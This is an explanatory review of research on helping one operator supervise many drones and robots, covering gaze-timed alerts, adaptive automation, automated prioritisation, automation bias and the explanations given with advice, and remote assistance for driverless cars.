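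The agents also asked some questions of little value. For example, the agent that controlled the instrument asked permission even for a small change to a sample's name.

Luthra and colleagues warn that results from one scientist and one instrument may not apply to other teams. A robot operator would also have less time to catch mistakes. After the scientist asked for a change to the running experiment, the instrument typically took 22 minutes to make its first measurement with the new settings, and twenty drones could finish searching the wrong valley in that time.

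## Can tracking the operator's attention prevent missed events?

An operator who misses an event makes no request for software to check, so the software needs other evidence, such as where the operator is looking. In one laboratory task, alerts timed by the operator's eye movements halved the damage to drones compared with no alerts. In a later experiment, a plain alarm that ignored eye movements worked about as well as alerts timed by them. In these and similar trials, each person supervised 2 to 12 robots.

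### What software can estimate about attention

Estimating what an operator wants is different from estimating what they have noticed or how much more they can handle. The table compares the four kinds of estimate.

| What the software estimates | Typical evidence | Problem it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator wants | Requests, other actions and context | Mismatched requests |
| What the operator has seen | Eye movements, or a log of opened reports | Missed events and false beliefs |
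| Which robot the operator would help next | Earlier choices between robots | Helping the wrong robot first |
| Whether the operator is overloaded | Pupil size, heart rate or falling performance | Taking on more work than one person can do |

Eye movements can help show whether a coordinator has missed a problem or chosen to leave it. If they haven't looked at a circling drone, they have probably overlooked it, and an alert would help. If they have looked at it twice and moved on, they may have left it there on purpose. But people can look at something without taking it in, so a glance is only weak evidence that the coordinator understands the problem.

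### Predicting a missed event from eye movements

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory used the ideas behind fan-out to build a model that predicts, moment by moment, whether an operator will miss a particular event. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues tested it in a simulation where drones took damage if they flew through hazard areas (*Dynamic Operator Overload*, 2014).

Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues describe the task and the model in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*. One person supervises five drones that fly in straight lines to targets on a map with 18 hazards. Every four seconds, one hazard jumps to a new place. If it lands in a drone's path, the person has to steer the drone around it or choose another target. When a drone reaches its target, the person must find an object in a photograph and can't control the map until they do.

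The model uses three measurements for each drone that is heading for a hazard:

- the time between the moment its path first crosses the hazard and the moment it would arrive there
- how long the operator takes to look at the objects involved
- how many times the operator looks at unrelated objects

The first corresponds to neglect time, the second to the delay from late noticing, and the third to the queue of other work. Every half second, the model combines them into a probability that the drone will take damage. If the probability is high enough, the hazard flashes blue.

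Suppose two drones are each 30 seconds from a hazard. The operator looked at the first drone immediately and has looked at little else since, so they are probably already planning a detour. They haven't looked at the second, and have looked at eight unrelated objects. The model would estimate a higher chance of damage for the second drone, and might trigger an alert only for that one.

In Breslow and colleagues' experiment, these alerts halved the damage rate compared with no alerts. That comparison can't show whether alerts without eye tracking would have worked just as well.

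### A plain alarm did as well

Gartenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with the same five-drone task. The first compared correct alerts with misplaced ones, using 22 students split into groups of about eleven. Both groups worked with the same model, but for one group a random hazard flashed instead of the dangerous one. The group with correct alerts averaged 1.86 damage events, and the group with misplaced alerts averaged 3.95.

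People soon stopped paying much attention to the misplaced alerts. They looked at 25% of them, compared with 61% of the correct ones. They were also less likely to fix a dangerous situation once they had looked at it (87% compared with 97%). The experiment had no group without alerts, so it doesn't show whether a misplaced alert is worse than no alert.

The second experiment, with 45 students, tested the timing of the alerts. One group got alerts timed by their eye movements. For the other group, the hazard flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it, wherever the person was looking.

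| Average | Alert timed by eye movements | Immediate alert |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the drone could reach the hazard | 26.8 seconds | 40.9 seconds |
| Time from looking at the alert to acting | 5.5 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Times people saw the problem but dealt with something else first | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Damage events | 3.77 | 2.70 |

There was less damage with the simpler alarm, but the difference could easily be chance. The kinds of error differed more clearly. With the immediate alert, people more often saw the problem, put it off and didn't get back to it in time. With the later alert, they tended more often not to look at the problem at all, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

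An alert can therefore come too early as well as too late. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that more than one alert may help. An early alert would give the operator time to notice the problem, and a second could remind anyone who had put it off. Eye tracking might be most useful for the second alert, because the software could skip it for operators already dealing with the problem.

Eye trackers also fail for some people. Across the two experiments, Gartenberg and colleagues had to discard the data of 10 of 81 students because the tracker had not followed their eyes well enough. An employer that relied on these alerts would need a different kind of alert for operators whose eyes the tracker could not follow well.

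### A test with a simulated convoy

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tried a simpler rule in a more realistic control room. Twenty-five people, mostly students with military training, each protected a convoy with the help of three simulated drones and their simulated operators. The participants used three large wall displays and a tabletop screen, and the experimenters interrupted each run twice with other work.

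The software alerted people to an important event, such as the loss of a drone, only if they didn't look at the relevant part of the main map display within three seconds. The alert was a message, a colour change or a blinking box. Each person did one run with these alerts and one without. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes.

Scores were higher on average with the alerts, but the order of the runs mattered. People who did the run without alerts first improved a lot in their second run, while people who started with the alerts did about equally well in both. Practice and alerts may each have raised scores by a similar amount. The first group would then have gained from both in its second run, while in the second group the gain from practice would have offset the loss of the alerts. Alternatively, the alerts may help only people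 who have already practised. Jei and colleagues recommend giving the alerts to one group and not to another, so that practice on an earlier run doesn't affect the comparison.

It is also unclear how the alerts helped, since 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed them. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts weren't intrusive, and suggest people may have used the information without realizing it. But the alerts didn't significantly shorten the time people took to make their first decision after an interruption. A few participants did describe using the alerts. One said a message about a lost drone prompted them to check whether the drone had been in a critical area.

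This study doesn't repeat Gartenberg and colleagues' comparison. It compared its alerts with no extra alerts, so a message after every important event, without eye tracking, might have worked just as well.

### Help that switches on when performance drops

Adaptive automation switches help on or off according to the situation or the operator's condition. It can respond to a drop in performance without using an eye tracker. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested this with one simulated drone and one simulated ground robot in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009).

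In each five-minute mission, people identified targets from the drone, helped the ground robot past obstacles and answered radio messages. Eight times per mission, a symbol on the map jumped to a new place, and they had to press a key if they noticed.

In a first experiment, 16 people worked without help. They noticed 35% of these changes when they were working with the drone, but only 13% of those that happened when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed. A flashing alert for one robot can evidently draw attention away from something else.

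In the second experiment, another 16 people worked under three conditions. In one, they had no help. In another, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point only if the person had spotted fewer than half of the first four changes. The table shows the averages, with the first two rows covering only the second half of each mission.

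| Measure | No help | Fixed help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help were clearly better than none. People noticed about 35% more changes with adaptive help than with fixed help, although the article gives this gain as 54% in one place. The difference in answers to the questions was not statistically significant.

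In 60 of the 64 missions with adaptive help, people got the same help at the same time as in the fixed condition. The adaptive help came on for everyone in the harder missions, and in the easier missions it stayed off for three people the first time and one person the second. This makes it hard to accept Parasuraman and colleagues' argument that adaptive help did better because it responds to each person's needs. Something else, possibly chance, must explain most of the difference.

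No participant had the help from the start of a mission, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting for performance to drop is better than helping from the start. One reason to wait is that people may come to rely too much on help that is always on.

The method also has to test the operator continuously. The software could score people because it had moved the symbols itself and recorded every change. On a real mission, it would have to either add harmless test events, which would take up some of the attention the method was meant to protect, or find real events that always require a response.

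### A control station that uses gaze

In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019), thirty people tested a control station for six simulated drones. Whenever a drone entered a mission area, the participant had to check a photograph for a target and press the right button before the drone left. Each session included 170 of these tasks.

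The new station added four features to an ordinary one. Three used colours or a number to show how little time was left. The fourth recommended which drone to deal with first, based on the time left, where the person was looking and how long they usually took. Suppose a job usually takes someone three seconds, and two drones have two and four seconds left. Starting with the more urgent drone would probably lose both jobs, so it is better to skip it and deal with the other.

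With the new station, people completed 97.3% of the jobs instead of 95.4%, and got 90.4% right instead of 88.4%. Each gain is about three jobs out of 170. They also took 2.9 seconds per job instead of 3.2.

These small gains are weak evidence about eye tracking, because only one of the four features used it. Participants rated that feature much less helpful than the change in screen colour, at 0.40 points compared with 1.27. Practice may also have contributed to the gains. Lim and colleagues write in their results that the order of the two stations was random, but in their procedure they write that people used the ordinary station first.

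They also found that people's pupils were about 3% smaller with the new station, and took this as a sign of lower workload. But pupils also respond to light, and the new station changed the colour of the screens.

### Telling the operator which robot to help next

Software can rank all the robots that need help instead of pointing out one missed event. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) tested this in a simulated search. Robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a building. Teams gained a point for every object fetched and lost one for every robot still inside at the end.

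Sixteen people first worked with two, four, six and eight robots. They scored best with four to six. With eight, most sent too many robots into the building and then had to spend the last minute getting them out with nothing collected. Only three held some robots back.

Crandall and colleagues then used the records to build a model of the mission. For each minute, the model ranked the kinds of help a robot might need, such as a new destination or a new route. There were about 110 billion possible sets of rankings, so they used a search program to find a good one. The model predicted that people with eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed those rankings.

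Twelve new people tested the recommendations with eight robots. They chose robots themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a "Next" button to let the computer choose. Scores did not differ significantly among the three methods, though the average was lowest when the computer chose.

One cause was that people lost track of what the robots were doing. Each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer when the computer chose the robot than when people chose for themselves, because they sometimes had to work out what was happening to the robot. With eight robots and many short interactions, this delay used up much of the time that the computer's better choices should have saved.

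Small changes in equipment could also make the predictions inaccurate. A computer upgrade between the two experiments made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one part of the job from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to correct the model before comparing its predictions with the results.

Highlighting changed people's choices only slightly. They agreed with the recommendations about 50% of the time when these were hidden and 60% when they were shown. But eight of the twelve participants liked highlighting best, and several said it helped them notice a robot they would otherwise have missed. Eight liked the computer's choice least, although it lowered their workload ratings.

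Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators' attention instead of dictating it. Participants' preferences support this, but the scores don't show that guidance works better than no guidance.

### Learning from the operator's own choices

An operator can watch four robots and pick the one that needs help most, but can't compare twelve quickly enough. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy et al., 2019) presents a method that learns from the choices people make with a few robots and applies what it learns to a larger team.

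The software gives each robot a score for how useful it would be for the operator to take control. It then uses the exponential model of choice, with each robot's score in place of a request's value and β equal to 1. If one of four robots has a score of 2 and the others have 0, the operator chooses the first 71% of the time under this model. The software learns the scores from recorded choices, by training a small neural network to make those choices as probable as possible. With a larger team, it then switches the operator to the robot with the highest score.

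Comparing robots matters because operators can help only one at a time. If one robot is close to a hazard and another is already in it, the operator helps the second. A simpler program might learn that the first robot needed no help, when the second just needed it more. In tests with a simulated operator, Swamy and colleagues' method and the simpler program both learned from four robots and then chose among twelve. Swamy and colleagues' method picked the robot that the simulated operator would have preferred 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler program.

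Twelve people then used the method in a video game where robots had to cross three rooms, avoid hazards and collect health packs. Each person first drove one robot, which taught the robots to imitate them, and then managed four. Finally, they managed twelve simulated robots, with and without automatic switching. Teams performed significantly better with switching. The statistical test seems to treat repeated attempts by the same 12 people as largely independent, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

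People rated the task as easier with automatic switching (4.50 versus 2.92 on a seven-point scale). They also felt more successful with it before they saw their scores, but afterward the difference was small and not statistically significant.

The software learned different habits for different people. One person preferred to help robots near the goal, where robots trained on that person's driving tended to fail. Another preferred to help them near health packs, for a similar reason.

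The test with real robots in *Scaled Autonomy* was much smaller. One of the researchers drove laps with three small wheeled robots, after training the software with two. Automatic switching improved the result again, but a test on one person who helped design the method is very weak evidence.

Swamy and colleagues had also tried highlighting the recommended robot. People in that pilot study tended to find it confusing and preferred automatic switching, the opposite of what Crandall and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference. Robots in the game needed only brief steering, so the operator could start helping at once, but in the building search the operator first had to work out which stage of its job a robot had reached. The game's software had also learned from each participant's choices, whereas the search model sometimes made recommendations that participants thought were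 wrong.

Software that copies an operator who chooses badly with four robots will also choose badly with twelve. A larger team may also call for a different strategy. In the building search, the best approach with eight robots was to keep some of them outside, which nobody would learn from working with four. Swamy and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest repeating the training as the team grows.

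### Taking over neglected robots

Software could also take control of a robot that the operator is neglecting. Brand and Schulte's helicopter assistant, for example, takes over a neglected task when the crew can't handle it and the risk is high.

A safe pause is the simplest form of takeover. If a drone is ten seconds from a hazard and the operator hasn't responded, the software can make the drone hover. This delays the search but avoids losing the drone. It works only if stopping is safe, and the operator still has to attend to the hovering drone later.

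If the software can complete a task itself, it may not need to wait until the operator neglects it. In Gartenberg and colleagues' simulation, the computer had the position of every drone and hazard, so it could have planned the detours itself. Alerts make more sense when software can detect an event but can't work out the right response, such as when a camera picks up an unidentified warm object near a river.

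Eye movements alone are a poor reason for the software to take control of a robot. An operator who hasn't looked at a drone for a minute may be leaving it to finish a long search, and an unexpected takeover could interrupt the search. The software would also have to tell the operator what it had done, as it would after altering an order.

### What changes with 50 robots

Alerts can reduce late noticing, but they don't give the operator more time. If each drone in the five-drone task ran into a new hazard every two minutes, the operator would face 2.5 hazards a minute. With 50 drones, there would be 25 a minute. If each hazard took the operator 5.5 seconds, the time people took to act after looking at a gaze-timed alert, 25 hazards would need about 138 seconds of work every minute. The operator couldn't keep up even with better alerts, so the drones would have to avoid most hazards by themselves.

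Eye tracking may also filter out fewer alerts as the team grows. In the timing experiment, the gaze-timed alert came about 14 seconds later than the immediate one. An operator who looks at each drone for two seconds can check seven drones in that time. That is enough for a team of five, so the software can skip alerts for problems the operator has already seen. With 50 drones, 43 would still be unchecked, and most problems would still trigger an alert.

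Group orders might help prevent missed events, as they help with requests. Software could track whether the operator has looked at each of five groups instead of each of 50 drones, and give one alert when several drones in a group have the same problem. But a glance at a group is poor evidence that the operator has noticed one damaged drone in it.

In all the alert experiments, the software also had a list of the events that mattered. An eye tracker can help show which of those events the operator hasn't looked at, but it can't detect a hiker in a camera picture if both the operator and the software have missed them. It could at least record which pictures nobody has looked at, so that someone can check them later.

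Some real operators need this help less than the laboratory tasks suggest. Waymo's cars signal when they need help, and the error in Austin was a wrong answer, which an alert about a missed event would not have prevented. The Melbourne pilot missed a reading, but a simple wind alarm would have drawn attention to it without an eye tracker.

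## What new errors can automated assistance cause?

When software advises an operator or acts for them, the operator may accept bad advice, lose track of the robots or end up competing with the software for control. The evidence is strongest for operators accepting bad advice. In one experiment with a three-vehicle convoy, people accepted more than half of the software's wrong suggestions when no reasons were shown, but only about a fifth when each suggestion came with a short reason. Nobody seems to have measured how often one wrong inference would misdirect a large team of robots.

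### Accepting a bad suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. It can cause new errors even when the software reduces the total number of errors. Suppose an operator working alone picks the right search area 85% of the time, and software suggests the right one 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and the operator accepts every suggestion, total errors fall from 15 to 10 in every 100 choices. But in 8.5 of those 10, on average, the operator would have chosen correctly without the software.

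Automated errors do the most harm when nobody can undo the action. For example, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which often runs in highly automated modes, shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*).

Their report covers the same experiment that Cummings and Mitchell later used to measure waiting. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft, and messages during the missions removed some targets from the list. With the most automated display, the computer still attacked a removed target unless the operator cancelled the attack.

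Participants allowed or ordered eight wrongful attacks, seven of them in the busier session. Mitchell and colleagues suspect automation bias because people with the most automated display made more of these errors than people with either of the two middle displays. People with the plainest display, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more errors than those two groups. With three people per display, the differences were far from statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that automation caused the wrongful attacks.

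The safest default is for an irreversible action to wait for the operator's approval rather than go ahead unless the operator objects. But people can approve without looking, as the hospital trials of one-click confirmation suggest, and sometimes there is no time to wait. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe a compromise for missile defence in which the operator can overrule the system until a time limit, after which it fires automatically.

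### Losing track of the robots

An operator who leaves routine decisions to software has less reason to look at the robots. If the software then fails, the operator must work out what the robots were doing before helping. In Crandall and colleagues' building search, 12 people who each supervised eight robots spent longer on each interaction when the computer chose which robot they dealt with.

Mitchell and colleagues expected their most automated display to reduce situation awareness, but people using it got the highest awareness ratings. The automation itself may partly explain this, because observers based the ratings on signs such as missed targets and the time aircraft spent waiting at targets, and a computer that fires automatically reduces both. The researchers also tested awareness with 12 questions per session, but dropped the answers because they didn't agree with the ratings.

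A helpful display can also draw attention away from other information. Many people with a graphical timeline watched it so closely that they rarely looked at the map, and they often flew aircraft straight through threats that the map showed. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed a target was due, then found the aircraft circling a different target.

One countermeasure is a compact display of what a robot is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews an experiment in which people worked with one simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display included the robot's predictions, without a significant rise in workload. An operator with 50 robots could not read 50 such displays,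 so the software would have to summarise each group or show details only for robots that need help.

### Why wrong advice can do more harm than wrong facts

Suppose software misreads a radio message about cell D1 and displays "hiker seen in B1 at 14:05". The operator can compare this with the message, or realise that the hiker couldn't have walked that far. If the display instead shows only "send the drones to B1", the operator doesn't know which fact to check, and can carry out the mistake by pressing one button. Advice also depends on a judgement about priorities, so it can be wrong even if all the facts behind it are right.

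Barnes and colleagues recommend a similar division of work. They think filtering information is a good task for automation, but choosing an action with serious consequences usually needs human oversight.

The four-aircraft experiment provides some indirect evidence. In the busier session, people who received suggested schedule changes scored lower on average than people who saw the same timeline without suggestions, but the only statistically significant gap was between the group with suggestions and the group with the most automated display. The experiment shows how advice can distract, but because the suggestions weren't false, it doesn't compare wrong advice with wrong facts. A direct test would give two groups the same error, presented to one as a fact and to the other as a recommendation.

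Automation that reports only facts still leaves the operator to decide what to do about each one, and someone directing 50 drones may not have time. A false report can also be as harmful as bad advice if nobody checks it before a machine acts on it, as when the remote assistant in Austin wrongly answered "No".

### Do reasons help operators reject bad advice?

A compromise is to recommend an action and show the fact behind it. The US Army Research Laboratory tested this with RoboLeader, a program that coordinates a team of robots so the operator can deal with one assistant instead of every robot. According to the 2018 review, Wright, Chen and colleagues had found automation bias in an earlier RoboLeader study, *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (2013), when the program had a lot of autonomy. It was unclear whether people had stopped checking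 the program or knew too little to overrule it.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 people, in three groups of 20, each guide a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one ground robot and one drone. Over three half-hour missions, an automated assistant called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from a commander's messages, but these arrived among many irrelevant messages while the participants were also looking for threats.

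| What the suggestion included | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | People who accepted at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.25 | 18 |
| A reason, such as "dense fog ahead" | 1.14 | 11 |
| A reason and the age of the information | 2.65 | 14 |

Giving a short reason reduced wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, but most of the benefit disappeared when the message also included the age of the information. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, since the fog may have cleared. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, used eye movements to look for the cause and concluded that people who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the most information were more likely overwhelmed.

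In a second experiment, the map also showed possible events on the alternative route, and the reasons had little effect on automation bias. Reasons may therefore help most when operators can't see the relevant facts for themselves.

The reasons didn't significantly change how long people took over the wrong suggestions, but this is weak evidence that reasons don't slow people down. The simulation paused while people decided, so they had no convoy to watch. The published times are also inconsistent. In the group without reasons, the average is 3.8 seconds for all decisions, but 7.5 seconds for right decisions and 8.0 for wrong ones. An overall average can't be lower than the averages of both its parts, so the researchers must have calculated the figures differently or made an error.

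Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested fuller explanations with students who directed a mixed team of simulated vehicles. For each of 24 missions, the software recommended one plan and offered a second. The second was better in three of every eight missions, because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Each student used three displays: one with the basic plan, one that added reasons, and one that also added predicted results and their uncertainty.

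People chose better plans as the display became more informative, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. According to Barnes and colleagues, people using the two more informative displays accepted fewer bad recommendations and also rejected fewer good ones. Both changes matter, because an operator could avoid every bad recommendation by rejecting all of them.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display, and separated the uncertainty from the other predictions. People again performed best with the fullest display, and the improvement was clearest when they had to reject a bad plan. But this time the fuller displays made people significantly slower. The evidence that fuller displays lead people to accept fewer bad plans is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so without slowing people down.

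Researchers from the same laboratory took part in both lines of work, so independent teams still need to confirm the results. The software was wrong in about a third of cases, which gave people good reason to keep checking. Highly reliable systems encourage complacency, so operators may check much less if an assistant is wrong only once in 200 suggestions. The assistant's reasons might then help less than in these experiments, because operators have to read them to benefit.

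### When operator and machine keep overriding each other

If an operator can't tell the software what they want, the two may keep overriding each other, which Panagopoulos and colleagues call a "conflict for control". In their later trial, 13 people each drove one simulated robot, and this conflict occurred when someone explored a side room and the software treated the detour as bad driving.

The loop continues because the software keeps using the same evidence without taking the operator's reversals into account. Suppose it estimates an 84% chance that the detour is a mistake, and that operators reverse a useful correction 5% of the time and an unwanted one 90% of the time. After one reversal, the estimated chance of a mistake should fall to 23%, and after a second to less than 2%. Software that counted reversals as evidence would therefore soon stop repeating the correction.

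As with repeated orders, this works for slips but not for false beliefs. If the operator doesn't know that the floor of the side room has collapsed, the software should show them the report of the collapse instead of turning the robot back again.

Panagopoulos and colleagues address this by letting the operator click on the destination, but they tested it with four operators who each drove one simulated robot, and they didn't measure conflicts. Clicking on a destination for each of 50 drones would also take a lot of time. For larger teams, designers can decide before the mission whether the operator or the software has the final say over each kind of decision. The software might control collision avoidance, for example, while the operator controls where the drones search. Fixed rules can fail in unforeseen situations, such as when a drone must fly close to a wall to see a survivor.

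### One wrong inference, fifty drones

Software that makes a single estimate of the operator's aim can send the whole team to the wrong place. Suppose the software directs 50 drones and its estimates are wrong 2% of the time. If it makes a separate estimate for each drone, and the errors are independent, each order misdirects one drone on average. If it makes one estimate for the whole team, the average is the same, but 49 orders out of 50 misdirect no drones and the other misdirects all 50. In a search, the remaining drones can usually cover the area that one stray drone misses, but if all 50 go to the wrong valley, none are left to search the right one.

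One wrong inference can also lead to others. Suppose the operator sends nine drones to B1 and eleven to B7, and the software wrongly changes ten of the B7 orders to B1. With 19 drones now going to B1, the remaining order to B7 would look like a slip too. The software would be using its own guesses as evidence of what the operator wants, and each change would make the next more likely. To prevent this, it should store the operator's original orders and base its estimates only on those.

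When an inference is uncertain, the software can limit the damage from a mistake by redirecting only part of the team. It might send 45 drones to B1 and let five continue to B7, as ordered, until the operator confirms. If the inference is wrong, the search of B7 still begins on time. But dividing the team slows the search even when the inference is correct, and some jobs, such as relaying a signal along a chain of drones, need the whole team.

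### Resisting an unusual order

An assistant trained on usual behaviour may question a sound order because it is rare. The differences among Schneider's seven drone crew members suggest this risk. Rare orders can also be the most important, since emergencies call for actions that operators seldom take.

Suppose that, of 1,000 orders, 20 are mistakes and 10 are unusual but correct. If the software can't tell the two kinds apart and questions 90% of each, it catches 18 mistakes but also challenges nine correct orders. Because of automation bias, some operators will abandon correct orders when challenged. If they did so as often as Wright and colleagues' participants accepted wrong suggestions that came without reasons, they would abandon about five of the nine. At the rate for suggestions that came with short reasons, they would abandon about two.

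If unusual orders matter ten times as much as ordinary ones, losing five of them does as much harm as 50 ordinary mistakes, far more than the 18 the software caught. The acceptance rates come from a different task, and people may be more firm in defending their own orders than in checking a suggested route. But the example shows that an assistant can catch more mistakes than it causes and still do more harm than good.

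The best countermeasure is to let the operator correct the assumption that led to the challenge. The 2018 review describes software that plans around three constraints when the operator knows that one no longer matters. If the software shows its reasons, the operator can tell it to ignore that constraint. IMPACT, a US military system for planning missions with mixed teams of vehicles, lets operators change constraints this way. In the search for the hiker, the operator might enter "one drone needed as a relay", and the software would stop challenging the order to B7. However, an operator with a false belief could switch off a constraint that still matters.

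### Can driverless cars reject dangerous advice?

In remote assistance for driverless cars, the vehicle requests advice from a person, so the new error is that the vehicle may follow bad advice. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox had given assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Of the two answers quoted in the report, Zoox's is the stronger. Zoox stated that its vehicle "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality" or creates a safety risk. Waymo stated only that its software "can also reject" suggestions when the software determines that this is appropriate. The Austin car's illegally passing a school bus is consistent with Waymo's statement, but it would contradict a general promise that cars ignore dangerous advice.

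A car can reject advice only if it has other evidence that the advice is wrong, but it asks for help because its own evidence hasn't settled the question. It might easily reject an instruction to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but it is much less likely to reject a wrong answer about whether a bus has its signals on if it couldn't determine that itself.

Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a US driving licence seems likely to have contributed to the Austin error, though the senator's office raises both possibilities. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting a foreign licence applies to its overseas staff. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. A delay that short could have mattered if the bus's signals had just changed, but the bus was already stopped with its lights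 flashing. An unusually long delay can't be ruled out, because the report gives no worst-case figure for Waymo.

Several companies said their cars are often designed to pull over or stop safely if they can't reach an assistant in time. This is sensible when the connection is lost, but it doesn't help when the assistant promptly gives a wrong answer. A car that stopped whenever an answer seemed doubtful would be safer beside a school bus, but could block an ambulance or a junction.

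None of the companies would disclose how often people intervene. That rate is needed to judge the risk, though it wouldn't test the assurance by itself. If one in ten of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides produced a question, one answer in 1,000 were dangerously wrong, and the cars rejected 90% of those dangerous answers, they would still follow about four a week. If only one ride in 100 produced a question, they would follow about one every two and a half weeks.

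To test the assurance, the companies would need to publish the following data, preferably for each kind of question:

| Data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Questions per 1,000 rides or miles | How often a person's answer can affect safety |
| Share of answers that were wrong | How reliable the assistants are |
| Share of dangerous answers that the car rejected | Whether the assurance is true |
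| Share of correct answers that the car rejected | Whether the car is too reluctant to accept help |
| What happened after the car followed a wrong answer | How much harm the errors cause |

Independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of answers. If a company reviewed only the answers that led to complaints or crashes, it would miss wrong answers that did no harm.

Companies could also test cars by deliberately giving them wrong answers in a simulator or on a closed track. If a car rejected 300 out of 300 dangerous answers, testers could be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of such answers. The result would apply only to situations like those tested, so the test should include many situations in which the car's own sensors can't determine the right answer.
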